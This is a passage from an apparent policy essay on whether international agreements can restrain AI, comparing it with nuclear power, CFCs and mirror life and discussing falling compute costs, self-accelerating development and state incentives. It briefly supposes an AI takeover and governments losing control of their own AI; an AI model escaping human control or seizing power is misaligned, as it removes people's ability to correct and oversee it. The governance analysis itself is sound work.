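Maas himself expects AI to be harder to restrain than most of his examples. Abandoned technologies often needed years of work before they could make money, belonged to a single institution, or disgusted the public. AI makes money at every stage of development, and many companies are building it.

An AI model also spreads as software once somebody has trained it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model like today's best would fit under the draft treaty's limit in a little over six years, rather than the ten it would take if the compute needed halved each year. Frontier AI can therefore resemble missile launchers, which inspectors could count, while the same capability a few years later resembles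 encryption software.

Another difference is how much harm one failure can do. AI Impacts observes that the dangers of past technologies mostly grew with the amount in use, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. A single AI system might endanger everyone, and if so, even rules as strict as those for nuclear power would be too weak. People can fix things after a car or stock market crash, but not after an AI takeover, so mirror life is a better comparison.

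No earlier technology sped up its own development as AI might. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, but the engineers set the pace. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the report of the ozone hole, which was fast for diplomacy, and CFCs did not become more potent during that time. At the doubling time that Fist and Khan report, AI would be able to complete software tasks sixteen times as long after the same period, so negotiators would be limiting a different technology from the one they had first discussed.

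Despite these differences, lessons about how people behave apply to AI better than lessons about how long a response can take. A government will reject a deal that keeps it permanently behind, whether the deal covers uranium or chips. A company with a deadline will be tempted to tell its inspectors less than they need to know. Trade penalties can still make it costly to stay outside an agreement, although they work less well against a country that can retaliate, as China can.

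Substitutes for more powerful AI would satisfy some users but not others. A hospital or a software company could get much of what it wants from existing models, or from specialised systems that design drugs but can't hack. A government that wants the strongest AI for its armed forces would not accept a weaker one. It would need some other reason to stop, such as fear of losing control of its own AI or confidence that its rival had stopped too.
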